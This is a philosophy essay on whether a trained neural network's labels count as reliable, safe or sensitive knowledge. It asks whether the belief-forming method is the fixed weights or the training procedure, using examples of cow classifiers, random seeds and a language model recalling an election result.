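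Goldman could respond by assessing the basic processes through which people learn concepts and methods. Hatfield thinks this is unlikely to work, because theories of learning place no limits on the content or truth of what someone learns. He compares a human learner to a general-purpose machine that can run many programs and is only as reliable as its programming. People get their programming mainly from their culture. He cites the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who denied that any human beings are unmodified by the customs of a particular place. Hatfield concludes that we should assess a person who has already grown up in a culture.

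The trained network is the counterpart of that person. An untrained network has random weights and no abilities worth assessing, and a learning algorithm has no success rate without data. Sutherland's theorem about the VC dimension supports this: if the set of possible classifiers is rich enough relative to the amount of training data, every learning algorithm does badly on some distribution.

However, the training procedure includes the data. Once the data and the source of the later photographs are fixed, the procedure's networks have a definite rate of being right. Hatfield himself expects animals in the wild to learn about their environment with reasonable success, which is a judgement about the reliability of learning in a particular setting. His argument works against assigning a reliability to the learning algorithm alone, which the training-procedure view doesn't need to do.

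If a training procedure does well mainly because of its data, the credit for its reliability seems to belong to the developers who collected the data. Hatfield similarly thinks that an assessment of how people learn becomes largely an assessment of their society. A poor training procedure might then be a fault in how the developers work rather than in the network's own method.

### Reliability by accident

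Another reason to include training is that knowledge seems to rule out being right by accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Unger proposed in 1968 that a person knows something if and only if it is "not at all accidental" that they are right about it.

Two teams could end up with networks that have exactly the same weights. One team trained on photographs of cows in meadows, on beaches and in car parks, and nearly all of its seeds would have led to reliance on shape. The other team used the procedure from the cow example, in which only 30% of seeds lead to reliance on shape. Both networks label the beach photograph "cow" in the same way, and they would agree on every other photograph. If only the second team's label is accidentally right, the difference must come from how the networks were trained.

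The second team's network came to rely on shape by accident, but given that it does, getting this cow right took little luck. If a school randomly assigns a child to its only good mathematics teacher, she is lucky, but she can still know that her sums are correct. Being lucky to acquire an ability doesn't obviously make each successful use of it lucky.

The claim that the second team's network succeeds by accident is more convincing if we look at what training rewarded. Every cow in that team's photographs stood on grass, so relying on shape earned the same reward as relying on grass. Training favoured networks that could label cows in meadows, so success there is not accidental. Success on beaches is a by-product, because nothing in the data favoured shape over grass. The first team's data penalised reliance on grass, so its network's success on beaches is what training rewarded. Although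 the two networks are identical, only the second team's is right by accident when it correctly labels a cow on a beach.

Checking what training rewarded can give a different result from counting seeds. An architecture might lead 99% of seeds to rely on shape even if every cow in the data stood on grass. The data would not have selected for shape, but it would be strange to call the outcome an accident. So a defender of the training-procedure view has reason to keep counting seeds.

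Other philosophers appeal to design. According to Rabinowitz, Alvin Plantinga holds that a process functions properly if it works as designed in the environment it was designed for, and that justification requires proper functioning. Rabinowitz disagrees, and imagines a brain lesion that makes a person believe that he has a brain lesion. The belief is always true, though the person has no evidence for it and the lesion isn't part of any design. Rabinowitz thinks the belief is justified unless something else counts against it. He adapted the case from one that Plantinga had used against Goldman to argue that reliability isn't enough for justification. Since the same sort of case can be used to support both sides, intuitions about accidental reliability are probably a poor guide.

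Lyons mentions two proposals about the environments in which to measure a process's reliability. Michael Bergmann and Peter Graham use the environment the process is designed for, while David Henderson and Terence Horgan use a whole range of possible worlds. Both proposals hold the process fixed and vary its surroundings, so neither automatically includes other seeds. The sound-feature network would still rely on shape in a different possible world. Other seeds count only if we have already decided that the process includes training.

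### Reasons to leave training out

Training happens before the finished network forms any beliefs. Goldman kept belief-forming processes inside the believer because he took justification to depend on how well a believer deals with the input it receives. By this reasoning, the developers' choice of data is not part of the process. The changes to the weights are harder to classify because they happen in the same network that later labels the photograph. If a network in training is like a child, its training is part of the believer's own past, but if it is more like an embryo, the believer does not exist yet. Nothing about the weights seems to show which comparison is right.

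A network's lack of access to facts about its training is a weak reason to exclude training from the process. In *The Internalist Conception of Justification*, Goldman (1980) intends his theory to specify when beliefs are justified, not to be a rule for deciding what to believe. Lack of access would also count against the fixed-network view, since a network has no more access to its accuracy than to its random seed.

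A comparison with evolution gives a better argument against the training-procedure view. Human vision evolved over a long history in which many mutations were useless or harmful, and a slightly different history might have led to worse eyes, but nobody concludes that vision is unreliable. A defender of the view has to explain why a network's origins matter if ours don't. She could reply that natural selection tested our ancestors' eyes in roughly the conditions in which they used them, while nobody tested the network on beaches. That reply is fair for the cow example, but it makes the justification of the label depend on testing, and a network could be tested even if its training procedure was unreliable.

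Virtue reliabilists, including Ernest Sosa and John Greco, explain knowledge through the believer's abilities. For Sosa, a person knows something if her belief is true because of her competence, much as an archer's arrow can hit the target because of her skill rather than a lucky gust of wind. Lyons mentions two conditions that Sosa attaches to competence: "shape", which includes whether the person is alert or drunk, and "situation", which includes the lighting. For a network, the shape might include whether any weights are corrupted, and the situation might include the image quality. Neither condition concerns how the believer acquired the competence. The beach label is correct because the network is good at recognising shapes, and the seed only explains how it became good at this.

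Greco adds that an ability must be a stable and integrated part of the believer's cognitive character, which excludes oddities like the brain lesion. Abilities usually become integrated over time, but integration is a feature of the believer as it is now. If a trained network has it, any network with the same weights has it too, whatever its past.

### Good weights without training

A network that was never trained is the hardest case for the view that the process includes training. Suppose a computer picks every weight at random, and the weights happen to match those of a sound-feature network. This is possible because a trained network's weights are among the settings the computer can represent, but it is extremely unlikely for a network of any useful size. The random network labels the cow on the beach correctly and would also label 98% of atypical photographs correctly.

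The conditions discussed so far separate the two networks in different places:

| Condition on the method | Trained sound-feature network | Same weights, drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| It is reliable | Met | Met |
| It developed partly through learning | Met | Not met |
| It works according to a design | Disputable | Not met |
| It came from a procedure that is reliable on atypical photographs | Not met | Not met |

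On the fixed-network view the networks are equally good, and Alston comes close to agreeing. He argues that we needn't look inside a belief-forming mechanism as long as it reliably maps inputs to outputs. His example is Sam, who keeps finding himself with firm beliefs about the weather in distant places, such as that it is 66 degrees Fahrenheit and raining in Bombay. Sam has no idea where these beliefs come from, but they have almost always been right, for long enough to rule out coincidence. Alston thinks Sam knows what the weather is like in Bombay. He denies that Sam's belief is justified, because Sam isn't aware of basing it on anything, but Alston prefers not to call it unjustified either.

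By this standard, the randomly drawn network could know that the animal is a cow. It might lack justification, but so might the trained network. Training teaches an image classifier to respond to shape, but doesn't obviously make it aware that shape is its reason. Alston's requirement that a believer be aware of the basis for its belief applies to the finished believer, so it doesn't give training any special role.

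Lyons has defended a condition on justification that depends partly on how a belief-forming system developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it through Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. Norman suddenly believes that the President is in New York, and BonJour thinks the belief is clearly unjustified. Lyons explains this by saying that a belief not based on inference must come from what he calls a primal system to be justified. Such a system develops through a combination of learning and innate constraints, and its outputs don't come from reasoning that the believer could observe by introspection. Norman's power seems to have arisen recently, perhaps from radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank, so it isn't a primal system.

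A trained classifier arguably meets Lyons's condition, since its architecture is something like a set of innate constraints and its weights come from learning. The randomly drawn network doesn't meet it, because it has learned nothing. But the condition doesn't require the learning to be reliable. A sound-feature network meets it whether 30% or 99% of seeds would have produced such a network. A shortcut network also meets it, and only its poor accuracy counts against it. So one can require a network to have a history of learning and still reject the training-procedure view.

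The draw looks much less accidental if the developers in the example test each network before keeping one. Suppose one draw in a million gives a sound-feature network and all the others guess among ten labels. If the developers keep the first network they draw, the procedure is right about 10% of the time. Now suppose they keep drawing until a network labels 20 atypical photographs correctly. A sound-feature network has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of passing this test, and a guesser has a one in 10²⁰ chance. The developers will almost certainly keep a sound-feature network, so the procedure is about 98% reliable, although it would take about 1.5 million draws on average.

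Repeatedly drawing random weights until a network passes a test is a learning algorithm, though a very slow one, even if nobody adjusts any weights. The network the developers keep could have exactly the same weights as the one from the lucky single draw. If its reliability seems less accidental, that is because the developers tested for it.

### A network that keeps learning

In all of these cases, the weights stay put once the network is in use. Suppose instead that the animal app updates its network every night, using photographs that users corrected during the day. With *w*ₜ for the weights on day *t*, *d*ₜ for that day's corrected photographs, and *U* for the updating rule:

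*w*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*w*ₜ, *d*ₜ)

label on day *t* = *f*(*w*ₜ, *x*)

The network now forms beliefs throughout its later training, so no one can exclude that training on the grounds that it happened before the believer existed. The fixed-network view also becomes ambiguous, because the weights keep changing. The method could be today's weights, which last only until tonight's update, or the network that persists from day to day, in which case it includes the updating rule and perhaps the users who supply the corrections.

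Later learning can change how lucky an early success looks. Suppose that 30% of runs rely on shape when the app is released, and that the corrections gradually lead most of the others to switch from the shortcut to shape, so that 95% rely on shape after a month. The procedure's reliability on atypical photographs then rises from 30.8% to 93.2%. A run that relied on shape from the start and hardly needed correcting has almost the same weights after a month as on the first day. But its reliance on shape no longer depends much on the seed, because the corrections would probably have led it to rely on shape even if it had started with the shortcut.

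On the training-procedure view, this network's labels have become far more reliable even though the network has barely changed. This seems less odd when we consider a birdwatcher who happened to pick up good habits and has since spent years checking her guesses against experts' answers. She is in a better position than a beginner with the same habits, because she would have found out by now if they were bad.

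The outcome is different if the app learns from its own labels. If a network's labels are its beliefs, its earlier beliefs are then among the inputs to the process that produces later ones. Goldman's historical theory therefore applies to this part of training, and the earlier beliefs have to be justified. In 1,000 photographs, 100 of them atypical, a shortcut network gets about 884 labels right. The labels may look like good training data overall, but 98 of the 100 for atypical photographs are wrong, so learning from them would reinforce the network's reliance on the background in exactly the cases where it leads to mistakes. If the developers then score the updated network against its own earlier labels, it will seem nearly perfect, but they will have made the same mistake as the woman who checked a device by trusting it.

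A sound-feature network can do well in these conditions, since 98% of the labels it learns from are correct. But if the seed had led to a shortcut network, nothing in the later training would have corrected it. A year after release, the sound-feature network's correct label for a cow on a beach would still depend on which seed was originally drawn.

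## Do safety and sensitivity compare across training runs?

A different seed would probably have given the developers a network that got the beach photograph wrong. That mistake matters for safety only if it could easily have happened. Sensitivity depends on the belief the method would have produced if there had been no cow. If the method is the trained network, another network's mistakes are irrelevant to both conditions. If the method is the training procedure, those mistakes can matter for safety, but only if the developers could easily have used another seed. Even then, the beach label is unsafe only on versions of safety that count false beliefs other than "there is a cow". Sensitivity rarely depends on the seed on either view of the method.

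### Why both conditions mention a method

In Nozick's example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well, but if he were ill, her relatives would deceive her into believing he was well. Without a method clause, her belief is therefore insensitive, and it is also unsafe if he could easily have been ill that day. The clause solves both problems by excluding the situations in which she relies on her relatives instead of her eyes.

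*Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Baker-Hytch, 2018) describes a case closer to the choice between networks. Lizzie believes that it is raining because her trustworthy roommate Laura just came in from the rain and told her so. Lizzie nearly checked a weather app instead, but the app is faulty and shows last week's forecast of constant rain. If she had used it, she would have believed that it was raining even on a dry day. She surely knows that it is raining, so the app's errors shouldn't count against her. But her method could be described as broadly as trusting testimony or as narrowly as trusting Laura about weather that Laura has just seen, and the broader descriptions include more informants who might be wrong.

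Someone who reads a label from a sound-feature network is in a similar position if the developers nearly released a shortcut network instead. The shortcut network is like the faulty app if her method is trusting this particular network, but its mistakes belong to her method if she trusts whatever network the developers release.

The main defenders of the two conditions have different standards for what counts as the same method. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick held that two methods differ only if the difference is accessible to the believer. A tourist looking at her phone can't tell which seed the developers used, so by this standard she uses the same method whichever network the app contains.

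Pritchard drops the accessibility requirement because people can be wrong about how they formed a belief. His version of safety compares beliefs that the person forms "in the same way", which leaves open how finely to distinguish ways of forming beliefs. It allows relying on a sound-feature network and relying on a shortcut network to count as different ways, but doesn't require it.

Williamson also rejects accessibility, and he divides bases (his word for methods) very finely by facts outside the believer. Suppose one woman always wears her wedding ring and another often takes hers off. For Williamson, someone who judges from their rings that both are married has used two different bases. By the same reasoning, reading a label from a sound-feature network and reading one from a shortcut network are different bases, even if the screen looks identical. Errors made with one network can still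 count against a belief formed with the other, however, because Williamson also counts false beliefs on *similar* bases. Baker-Hytch quotes him as accepting that his account faces the generality problem, since someone has to say how similar the bases must be.

Sosa is the least explicit. In his early work on safety, he holds that a person knows something only if she believes it through a safe "indication" or "deliverance". For a network, the deliverance could be the label on the screen, regardless of what produced it, or the label as produced by these particular weights.

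### Which situations are close

Defining the method broadly lets us compare other training runs, but a false belief in one of them counts against safety only if that situation is close, meaning it could easily have happened. Eyesight, for example, would produce false beliefs in a world run by a deceiving demon. Sceptics use such possibilities to argue that people don't know what they see, but defenders of safety can reply that such a world is too different from ours to count.

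There is a good case that training runs with other seeds are close possibilities. A seed is an arbitrary number, and the developers could have typed 18 instead of 17 without changing their plans, budget or beliefs about animals. Using a different architecture, however, would have required a different engineering decision.

Close situations don't have to share the whole of the actual past, so the fact that the network was already settled months before anyone took the photograph doesn't rule out situations in which training produced a different one. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally walks into a showroom and sees red shoes under red lights. She doesn't know that they are red if the owner could easily have put out white shoes instead, even though he would have done so before she arrived. If close situations had to share the past, many beliefs about it would be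 trivially safe. Someone who remembers going to the gym yesterday would be right in every close situation, however poor her memory, because she went to the gym in all of them.

The identity of the believer might exclude other seeds, even though the date of the training run doesn't. A belief is safe if *this* believer could not easily have been wrong. If the developers had used another seed, the tourist would have been the same person, and she would have read a different label. But if the believer is the trained network, a network with entirely different weights is arguably a different believer, and its mistake would not be this network's mistake. The luck of the seed therefore counts more plausibly against the tourist's belief than against the network's. A defender of the training-procedure view could say that the believer is something that survives retraining, such as the app, but would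 then have to explain why the app has beliefs and the network inside it doesn't.

Pritchard's analysis of luck doesn't settle the matter. On his account, an event is lucky for someone if it matters to her and actually happens, but doesn't happen in a wide class of close situations with the same relevant initial conditions. The beach label wasn't lucky if those conditions include the finished weights, but it was lucky if they include only the architecture, the data and the learning algorithm.

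The versions of safety also differ in how much error they tolerate. Sosa and Williamson allow no false beliefs in any close situation. Pritchard allows a few, if none are in the closest situations. He compares two people shot at by snipers, one missed by a metre and the other by a centimetre, and says the second was luckier because the situation in which he would have died was closer to what actually happened.

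This idea is hard to apply to seeds because they aren't ordered by similarity. If seed 18 is very close, so is every other seed, and one bad seed among billions makes the label unsafe even for Pritchard. If all seeds are close but none is very close, he can tolerate a minority of bad ones. In the cow example, 70% of seeds are bad, so his condition fails either way. A procedure with only 1% bad seeds could meet the condition if seeds are close but not very close.

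If every seed were close, safety would almost certainly fail on Sosa's and Williamson's accounts, which tolerate no error in close cases. Even if each seed had a 99% chance of giving a good network, 100 randomly chosen seeds would all be good only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and few real procedures can be so dependable that no possible seed gives a bad network. Anyone who wants to keep zero tolerance and still allow knowledge from neural networks therefore has a strong motive to deny that most seeds are close, or to accept the fixed-network view.

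The fixed-network view doesn't completely avoid the problem. The sound-feature network mislabels 2% of atypical photographs, and if the tourist could easily have taken one of the mislabeled ones, a strict version of safety may count that mistake too. The network's label is safe only if its mistakes are on photographs quite unlike this one.

### Which false beliefs count

Suppose the method is the training procedure and other seeds are close. Then in most close situations, the tourist reads "seal" from a shortcut network. Her belief is false, but it isn't the belief that there is a cow. The same is true if the app only answers yes or no, since a shortcut network would lead her to believe that there is no cow.

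A belief can be safe even if the person might not have formed it. If someone sees a car coming, her belief that it is coming is just as safe even if she might have looked at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car. Sosa's version of safety counts only false beliefs in the same proposition, so the beach label is safe even though most seeds would have led to a mistake.

Williamson's version leads to the opposite verdict because it counts any false belief that the same method produces. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes what is written on them. Pat comes to believe from the first card that oranges are fruits, and from the second that America is a province of Australia. If the card is Pat's only basis for believing that oranges are fruits, Pat doesn't know it. On the training-procedure view, drawing a seed for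 a training run is rather like drawing a card.

The luck of the seed matters in a less obvious way on Sosa's version. Suppose the cow stands in a field where a horse might easily have stood instead. Nearly every run would label the actual photograph correctly. But if the developers had used another seed *and* the horse had been there, a shortcut network would probably have labelled the horse "cow", and the tourist would have falsely believed there was a cow.

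The table gives the verdicts on a sound-feature network's correct label, assuming for simplicity that shortcut networks never output "cow" for photographs like the one of the beach.

| Method | Other seeds | False beliefs that count | Cow on a beach | Cow in a field, where a horse might easily have stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Irrelevant | Any | Safe | Safe |
| Training procedure | Not close | Any | Safe | Safe |
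| Training procedure | Close | Only "there is a cow" | Safe | Unsafe |
| Training procedure | Close | Others too | Unsafe | Unsafe |

There are good reasons to count other beliefs that the method produces. Grundmann (2020), in *Saving safety from counterexamples*, defends safety as a condition on methods. On his version, a belief is safe if its method produces only true beliefs in the actual situation and in the relevant close ones. He imagines a coin with "43 + 88 = 131" written on one side and the opposite claim on the other. Someone tosses it and believes that 43 + 88 = 131 because that side landed face up. This belief could not have been false, because arithmetic could not have been different, but tossing a coin is a very unreliable way to do sums.

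Beliefs about particular objects raise the same problem. If the tourist's belief is that *that animal* is a cow, it is about an animal that could not have been a horse. On a version like Sosa's, the belief is then safe whatever the app contains, including a shortcut network. (The table avoids this by using the belief that there is a cow there, which could have been false.)

If other beliefs count, we need a rule for which ones. If all the method's beliefs count, a person who sees a cup on the table may fail to know that it is there just because someone could easily have left a fake spoon beside it. Grundmann admits in a note that his version may have this sceptical result. Counting only beliefs with similar contents avoids it but treats some other lucky beliefs as knowledge. Grundmann imagines a drum of cards on which all the mathematical statements are true and all the others are false.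 If a person draws a mathematical card and believes what is written on it, she could not easily have formed a false belief with similar content, but she was lucky not to draw one of the other cards. Bin Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, argues that no existing rule for choosing the relevant propositions gives the right verdict on either of two test cases, one of lucky belief and one of knowledge.

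This difficulty is less serious for the beach label. "Seal" and "cow" answer the same question about the same photograph, so almost any rule that counts other beliefs at all should count a false belief that there is a seal. It is harder to say whether the network's mistakes about lizards should count against its beliefs about cows.

### Varying the patient and keeping the algorithm

Vandenburgh has applied safety to machine learning in the most detail. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* evaluates the safety of the user's belief by comparing the user's situation with similar ones in which the algorithm gives the same output. The patients, backgrounds and places of use vary across these situations, while the algorithm stays fixed.

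The main example is a network that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of healthy and infected patients came from different collections, and the network learned to use differences between the collections, such as how much space appears above a patient's shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues made artificial images that combined healthy lungs with background features from infected patients' images, and the network did worse on them. If the network would also diagnose a healthy patient in the same position as infected, its correct diagnosis of an infected patient is unsafe. For an animal classifier that correctly identifies a gull over water, the equivalent test is to replace the gull with a warbler and keep the water.

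Safety also depends on where the network is used. Suppose that a network reliably tells Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, its Covid diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, all of its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, even the correct ones, because the network could easily have been diagnosing a SARS patient instead. Vandenburgh suggests that a situation is close if its probability, given the algorithm's output, is above some threshold.

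We can extend this rule to seeds, though Vandenburgh doesn't. Return to the earlier example in which half of the beach photographs show cows. Across all seeds, about 3% of the "cow" labels for these photographs are wrong. Now suppose that half of the animals photographed in fields are cows and half are horses, and that shortcut networks label 98% of both "cow". Sound-feature networks still label 98% of the cows and 1% of the horses "cow". Across all seeds, the share of "cow" labels that are wrong is then

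(0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.98) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 1.96) ≈ 41%.

For sound-feature networks alone, it is about 1%. With a threshold of 5%, the field label would therefore be unsafe and the beach label safe, as in the third row of the table.

Vandenburgh explains why closeness can't be measured directly, for example by comparing images pixel by pixel. A patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to the left, yet the pixels would be very different. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the distance between the two images would be zero, although such a swap could not easily have happened. Distances between seeds or between sets of weights are equally poor guides to what the developers might easily have done.

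A network can also use an irrelevant feature and still be safe. In an example from the same paper, *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, and a model has to report *x*. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and outputs 1 if *z* is above 0.5. *y* affects the calculation but never the answer, since *z* is 0 whenever *x* is 0 and at least 1 whenever *x* is 1. So a network that takes some account of grass can still produce safe labels.

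Keeping the algorithm fixed suits Vandenburgh's purpose, which is to decide whether people should trust an algorithm they already have. Vandenburgh assumes a fixed algorithm from the start and does not argue that other training runs are irrelevant.

A related proposal avoids closeness. Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, objects that similarity between situations can depend on facts that have nothing to do with the believer's evidence. Suppose someone sees a rock that looks like a sheep and believes there is a sheep in the field, and there happens to be one out of sight. If sheep couldn't survive anywhere outside the field, the belief could not easily have been false, so it is safe, but it still isn't knowledge. The causal criterion instead concerns possible errors between the fact and the evidence. Such an error counts against a belief if it is likely or if it actually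 occurred. Here it occurred, because a rock caused the appearance of a sheep.

In the cow example, drawing a bad seed is a possible error between the animal and the label, and its 70% probability is surely high enough to count. If the tourist sees only the label, her belief is then unsafe, because a shortcut network could have produced "cow" from a horse on grass. If she can also see the beach, her evidence rules out grass, and her belief is nearly as safe as it would be with a sound-feature network. But the dispute about the method then becomes a dispute about the probability. The chance of a bad seed was 70% before training, but arguably zero at the time of the photograph, because the developers had already drawn a good one.

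### Why sensitivity rarely depends on the seed

Philosophers judge sensitivity by the closest situation in which the belief is false, and they measure closeness differently here. When they assess what would have happened if something had been different, they normally keep the earlier history as it was. For the beach label, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The belief is that there is a cow on the beach. In the closest situation where this is false, perhaps the cow has wandered off and a horse is standing in its place.
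2. This difference arises on the day of the photograph. Training ended months earlier, so the seed and the weights stay the same.
3. On the training-procedure view, the method clause requires the label to come from the same procedure. The actual run already meets that requirement. A new seed would be a further change, which the absence of a cow gives no reason to make.
4. The horse's photograph therefore goes to the same sound-feature network, which outputs "horse". The belief that there is a cow is sensitive on both views of the method.

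The same steps show that a shortcut network's label for a cow in a field is insensitive on both views. If the animal had been a horse, the network would still have output "cow". Sensitivity therefore depends on each network's own behaviour even if the method is the whole training procedure, so the label from a network that relies on grass doesn't count as sensitive just because other seeds produce networks that rely on shape.

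The argument has exceptions, because some facts would have affected training if they had been different. These include many of the facts that a language model learns from its training text, and facts about the training run itself. Suppose a developer correctly believes that her network relies on shape, and her only evidence is its validation score. In the closest situation where the belief is false, a different seed, or at least a different accident of training, has given her a shortcut network. That network has the same score, so she still believes it relies on shape, which makes her belief insensitive. The belief of the zoologist who tested her copy on beach photographs is less open to this problem, since a shortcut network would almost certainly have failed her test.

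The position of the method clause in the sensitivity condition also matters. The condition could require that if there were no cow *and the believer used the same method*, she wouldn't believe that there was one, or that if there were no cow, she wouldn't believe *by that method* that there was one. The philosopher Zhao illustrates the difference with a second grandmother, whose eyesight is so bad that she might mistake a sick person for a healthy one. She sees that her grandson is well, but if he were ill, her relatives would keep him away and tell her that he was fine. On the first version, her belief isn't sensitive, because if she looked at him when he was ill, she might still think he was well. On the second, it is sensitive simply because she wouldn't be using her eyes if he were ill.

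A tourist who photographs only cows can be in the same position. She photographs a cow in a field, and a shortcut network labels it "cow". If the animal had been a horse, she wouldn't have taken the photo. On the second version, her belief is therefore sensitive, even though the network can't tell a cow from a horse. On the first, we imagine her photographing the horse, and the network's reliance on grass counts against her belief. The first version is the better test of a network, but neither version involves networks trained from other seeds.

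Zhao objects that the first version is too demanding in other cases. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute and believes a few moments later that it is in the basement. He seems to know this, but if the bag had got stuck, he would still have believed it. The zoologist's belief that her network has labelled today's photograph correctly has the same weakness if her only evidence is the network's excellent record. If the network had made a rare mistake, its record would have been just as good, and she would still have trusted the label.

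Someone who wanted sensitivity to depend on the seed could require that, if there were no cow, most *runs* of the procedure would not output "cow". A sound-feature network's label for a cow in the field would fail this condition, because most runs would output "cow" for a horse in the field. Its label for a cow on the beach would pass, because neither kind of network outputs "cow" for a horse on a beach. So the beach label wouldn't count as lucky even under this altered condition.

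### Whether any rule for individuating methods works

These verdicts all assume that we have already decided what the method is. In *On Relativizing the Sensitivity Condition to Belief-Formation Methods*, Zhao argues that there is no principled way to decide this for sensitivity. Defining methods broadly leaves the original counterexamples in place, while defining them narrowly makes beliefs trivially insensitive. For example, a method this narrow might include both a network's weights and the exact image. The network must then output "cow" whenever anyone uses the method, even if the image is a forgery and there was never a cow. A defender of the fixed-network view must therefore hold the weights fixed and let the image vary.

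Baker-Hytch argues that for some beliefs, no choice of method gives the right result. He imagines Richard, a historian who correctly concludes from chronicles, coins and pottery that an ancient king called Alberich freed a group of slaves. The evidence is excellent, so Richard seems to know that Alberich freed them. But an assassin's bolt had missed the king by millimetres before he could do so. If it had hit him, the slaves would have rebelled and escaped, and Richard would have reached the same conclusion from different evidence of moderate quality. If his method is inference from manuscripts and archaeology, it would have produced a false belief in this close situation, so his belief is neither safe nor sensitive. If his method is inference from exactly the items he found, his belief is safe, but only because hardly any other situations are left to compare. It is also insensitive, since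 he would draw the same conclusion from those items even if it were false.

An image classifier avoids much of this dilemma. Its weights stay the same across thousands of photographs, so we can treat the trained network as the method and test it on many cases, without including any particular piece of evidence in the method. A chatbot that combines several documents to answer a historical question is closer to Richard. The quality of its answer depends on the details of those documents, and small changes in the past would have given it different documents.

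Grundmann is more optimistic. He argues that several of the best-known counterexamples to safety depend on individuating methods by what the believer can notice. In one from Kelp, a demon wants Russell to believe that it is 8:22, and plans to stop his grandfather clock at 8:22 if he comes downstairs at any other time. Russell happens to come down at exactly 8:22, and the clock is working normally. He seems to know the time, though he could easily have read a stopped clock. Grundmann replies that Russell's method is reading a *working* clock, and that reading a stopped one would be a different method, even though Russell couldn't tell the difference.

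By the same reasoning, the method of a tourist with a sound-feature network is relying on a sound-feature network, and the shortcut networks from other seeds are like the stopped clock. But if any favourable fact could be added to a method, every true belief could be made safe, so Grundmann limits what can be added. The normal causes of the believer's beliefs, her intentions, and what a cognitive process is designed for can all help to determine the method. Under these limits, someone who happens to read a clock during the only minute a day that it works doesn't have the method "reading the clock while it works", because people intend to rely on clocks that work all day. A shortcut network used on a dairy farm is much like that clock, so "using the network where every animal is a cow" wouldn't be the farmer's method.

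For users, these factors tend to support the fixed-network view when the network stays the same. Grundmann says that a man who always checks the same grandfather clock relies on that clock, even if someone could easily have replaced it with a fake. The zoologist, who keeps using one tested copy, is in the same position. The tourist's beliefs normally come from a series of networks, because the developers replace the network every month, so her method may well cover several seeds. For the network's own beliefs, the most relevant factor is what training fitted it to do. In the cow example, training fitted it to label animals in their usual surroundings, which probably do not include the beach.

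One of Grundmann's examples shows how generous his approach can be. Olivia wants to read a trustworthy clock in an area full of dummies and happens to choose the only real one. He says that her method is reading a genuine clock, since she intended to do that and did. Yet he also accepts the standard verdict that Henry, who looks at the only real barn in an area full of fake ones, doesn't know that it is a barn. He distinguishes the cases by insisting that a method can't include the object the belief is about, which excludes Henry's barn but not Olivia's clock, because the clock is only her instrument. That difference is real, but Olivia seems just as lucky as Henry. A tourist who wants a good animal app and happens to pick the only one with a sound-feature network is lucky in the same way, and it would be strange if her good intentions made her belief safe.

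Critics of safety have also constructed cases in which a small difference in how someone reaches a belief implausibly changes whether it counts as safe. Lucy sees a dachshund clearly where she could easily have seen a lifelike fake weasel instead. If she judges by sight that there is an animal in front of her, the same method could easily have led her to believe this falsely of the fake, whereas if she recognises a dachshund and infers that it is an animal, her method could not easily have led her to that mistake. She surely knows that it is an animal either way. Networks may differ in the same respect, since one might detect "animal" directly and another might infer it from "cow". A rule that made only the second network's answer safe would be hard to defend.

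Even if no fixed rule survives such cases, a theory of knowledge can keep the idea that knowledge excludes easy mistakes. It can let the conversation determine which close situations are relevant, much as Heller does for the generality problem. Or it can replace the method with the believer's competence. For a network, this again points towards the finished weights.

Williamson holds that whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows, so his version of safety can't be applied without first thinking about knowledge. This makes the generality problem less urgent for him, but it also makes safety less useful for deciding whether other seeds count as similar cases. People have firm intuitions about the grandmother and stopped-clock cases, but few have any about whether a correct label from a lucky seed is knowledge. Those who do probably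 formed them by first deciding what the method is.

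## Do facts stored in training have a different method from judgements on new inputs?

People have firmer intuitions about memory than about lucky seeds. Someone who remembers who won an election usually knows who won, even if nothing around her now shows it. A language model that answers from memory is in a similar position, but this is a problem for the fixed-network view, because with its weights fixed the model would name the same winner whoever had won. If the method includes training, the model would probably have learned the other candidate's name had that candidate won. The training-procedure view therefore makes this answer look better, although it made the beach label look worse. How much better depends on how reliably training stores the fact.

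### A close election

Suppose Ana Ruiz beat Tom Hale by twelve votes in an election for mayor. Newspapers reported the result, a language model's training text included the reports, and the trained model correctly answers "Ruiz" when asked who won.

The answer is *f*(*w*, *x*), just as the label for the cow was, but the information takes a different path, through the training data *D* instead of the input *x*:

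cow → *x* → label

election result → *D* → *w* → answer

In the election case, *x* is only a question, and its wording would be the same if Hale had won. All the model's information about the winner is in its weights.

Sensitivity depends on what the model would have believed by the same method if Ruiz had lost. If the method is the trained network, we keep the weights, ask again and still get "Ruiz", so the belief is insensitive. If the method includes training, we must also consider what the network would have learned. The newspapers would have reported Hale's victory and the network would probably have learned that instead, which makes the belief sensitive.

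A defender of the fixed-network view could say that a belief is insensitive only if the believer would still have held it *by the same method* had it been false. If Hale had won, different reports would have produced different weights, so nobody would have used this exact network, and the belief that Ruiz won counts as sensitive. But this condition also counts a lucky guess as sensitive. If the model had never learned the result from the reports and merely guessed "Ruiz", different reports would still have changed its weights slightly.

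Safety has a similar problem. Hale could easily have won, so the belief is unsafe if the close situations include one in which he wins and the network has the same weights. That situation seems far-fetched, because different training text would have to produce exactly the same network. If we exclude that situation, Ruiz won in every close situation in which this network exists. The belief is then safe, but a lucky guess by the same network would be just as safe.

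A better reply treats the stored result as something the method works on, like the photograph of the cow. The method would be the network's way of retrieving facts, and the stored facts could vary without changing the method. There is some evidence that a network can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it when the prompt is worded differently. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models received the same training on a set of target facts, written as statements, but had earlier been trained differently on other facts. Models that had previously seen only statements could complete 98.3% of the statements about capitals, but gave the right capital only 0.2% of the time when prompted with a request in list form. Models whose earlier training had used five forms of wording scored 97% on the same requests.

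But accepting this reply means giving up much of the fixed-network view, because we can't say what the network would have stored if Hale had won without considering how training would have gone.

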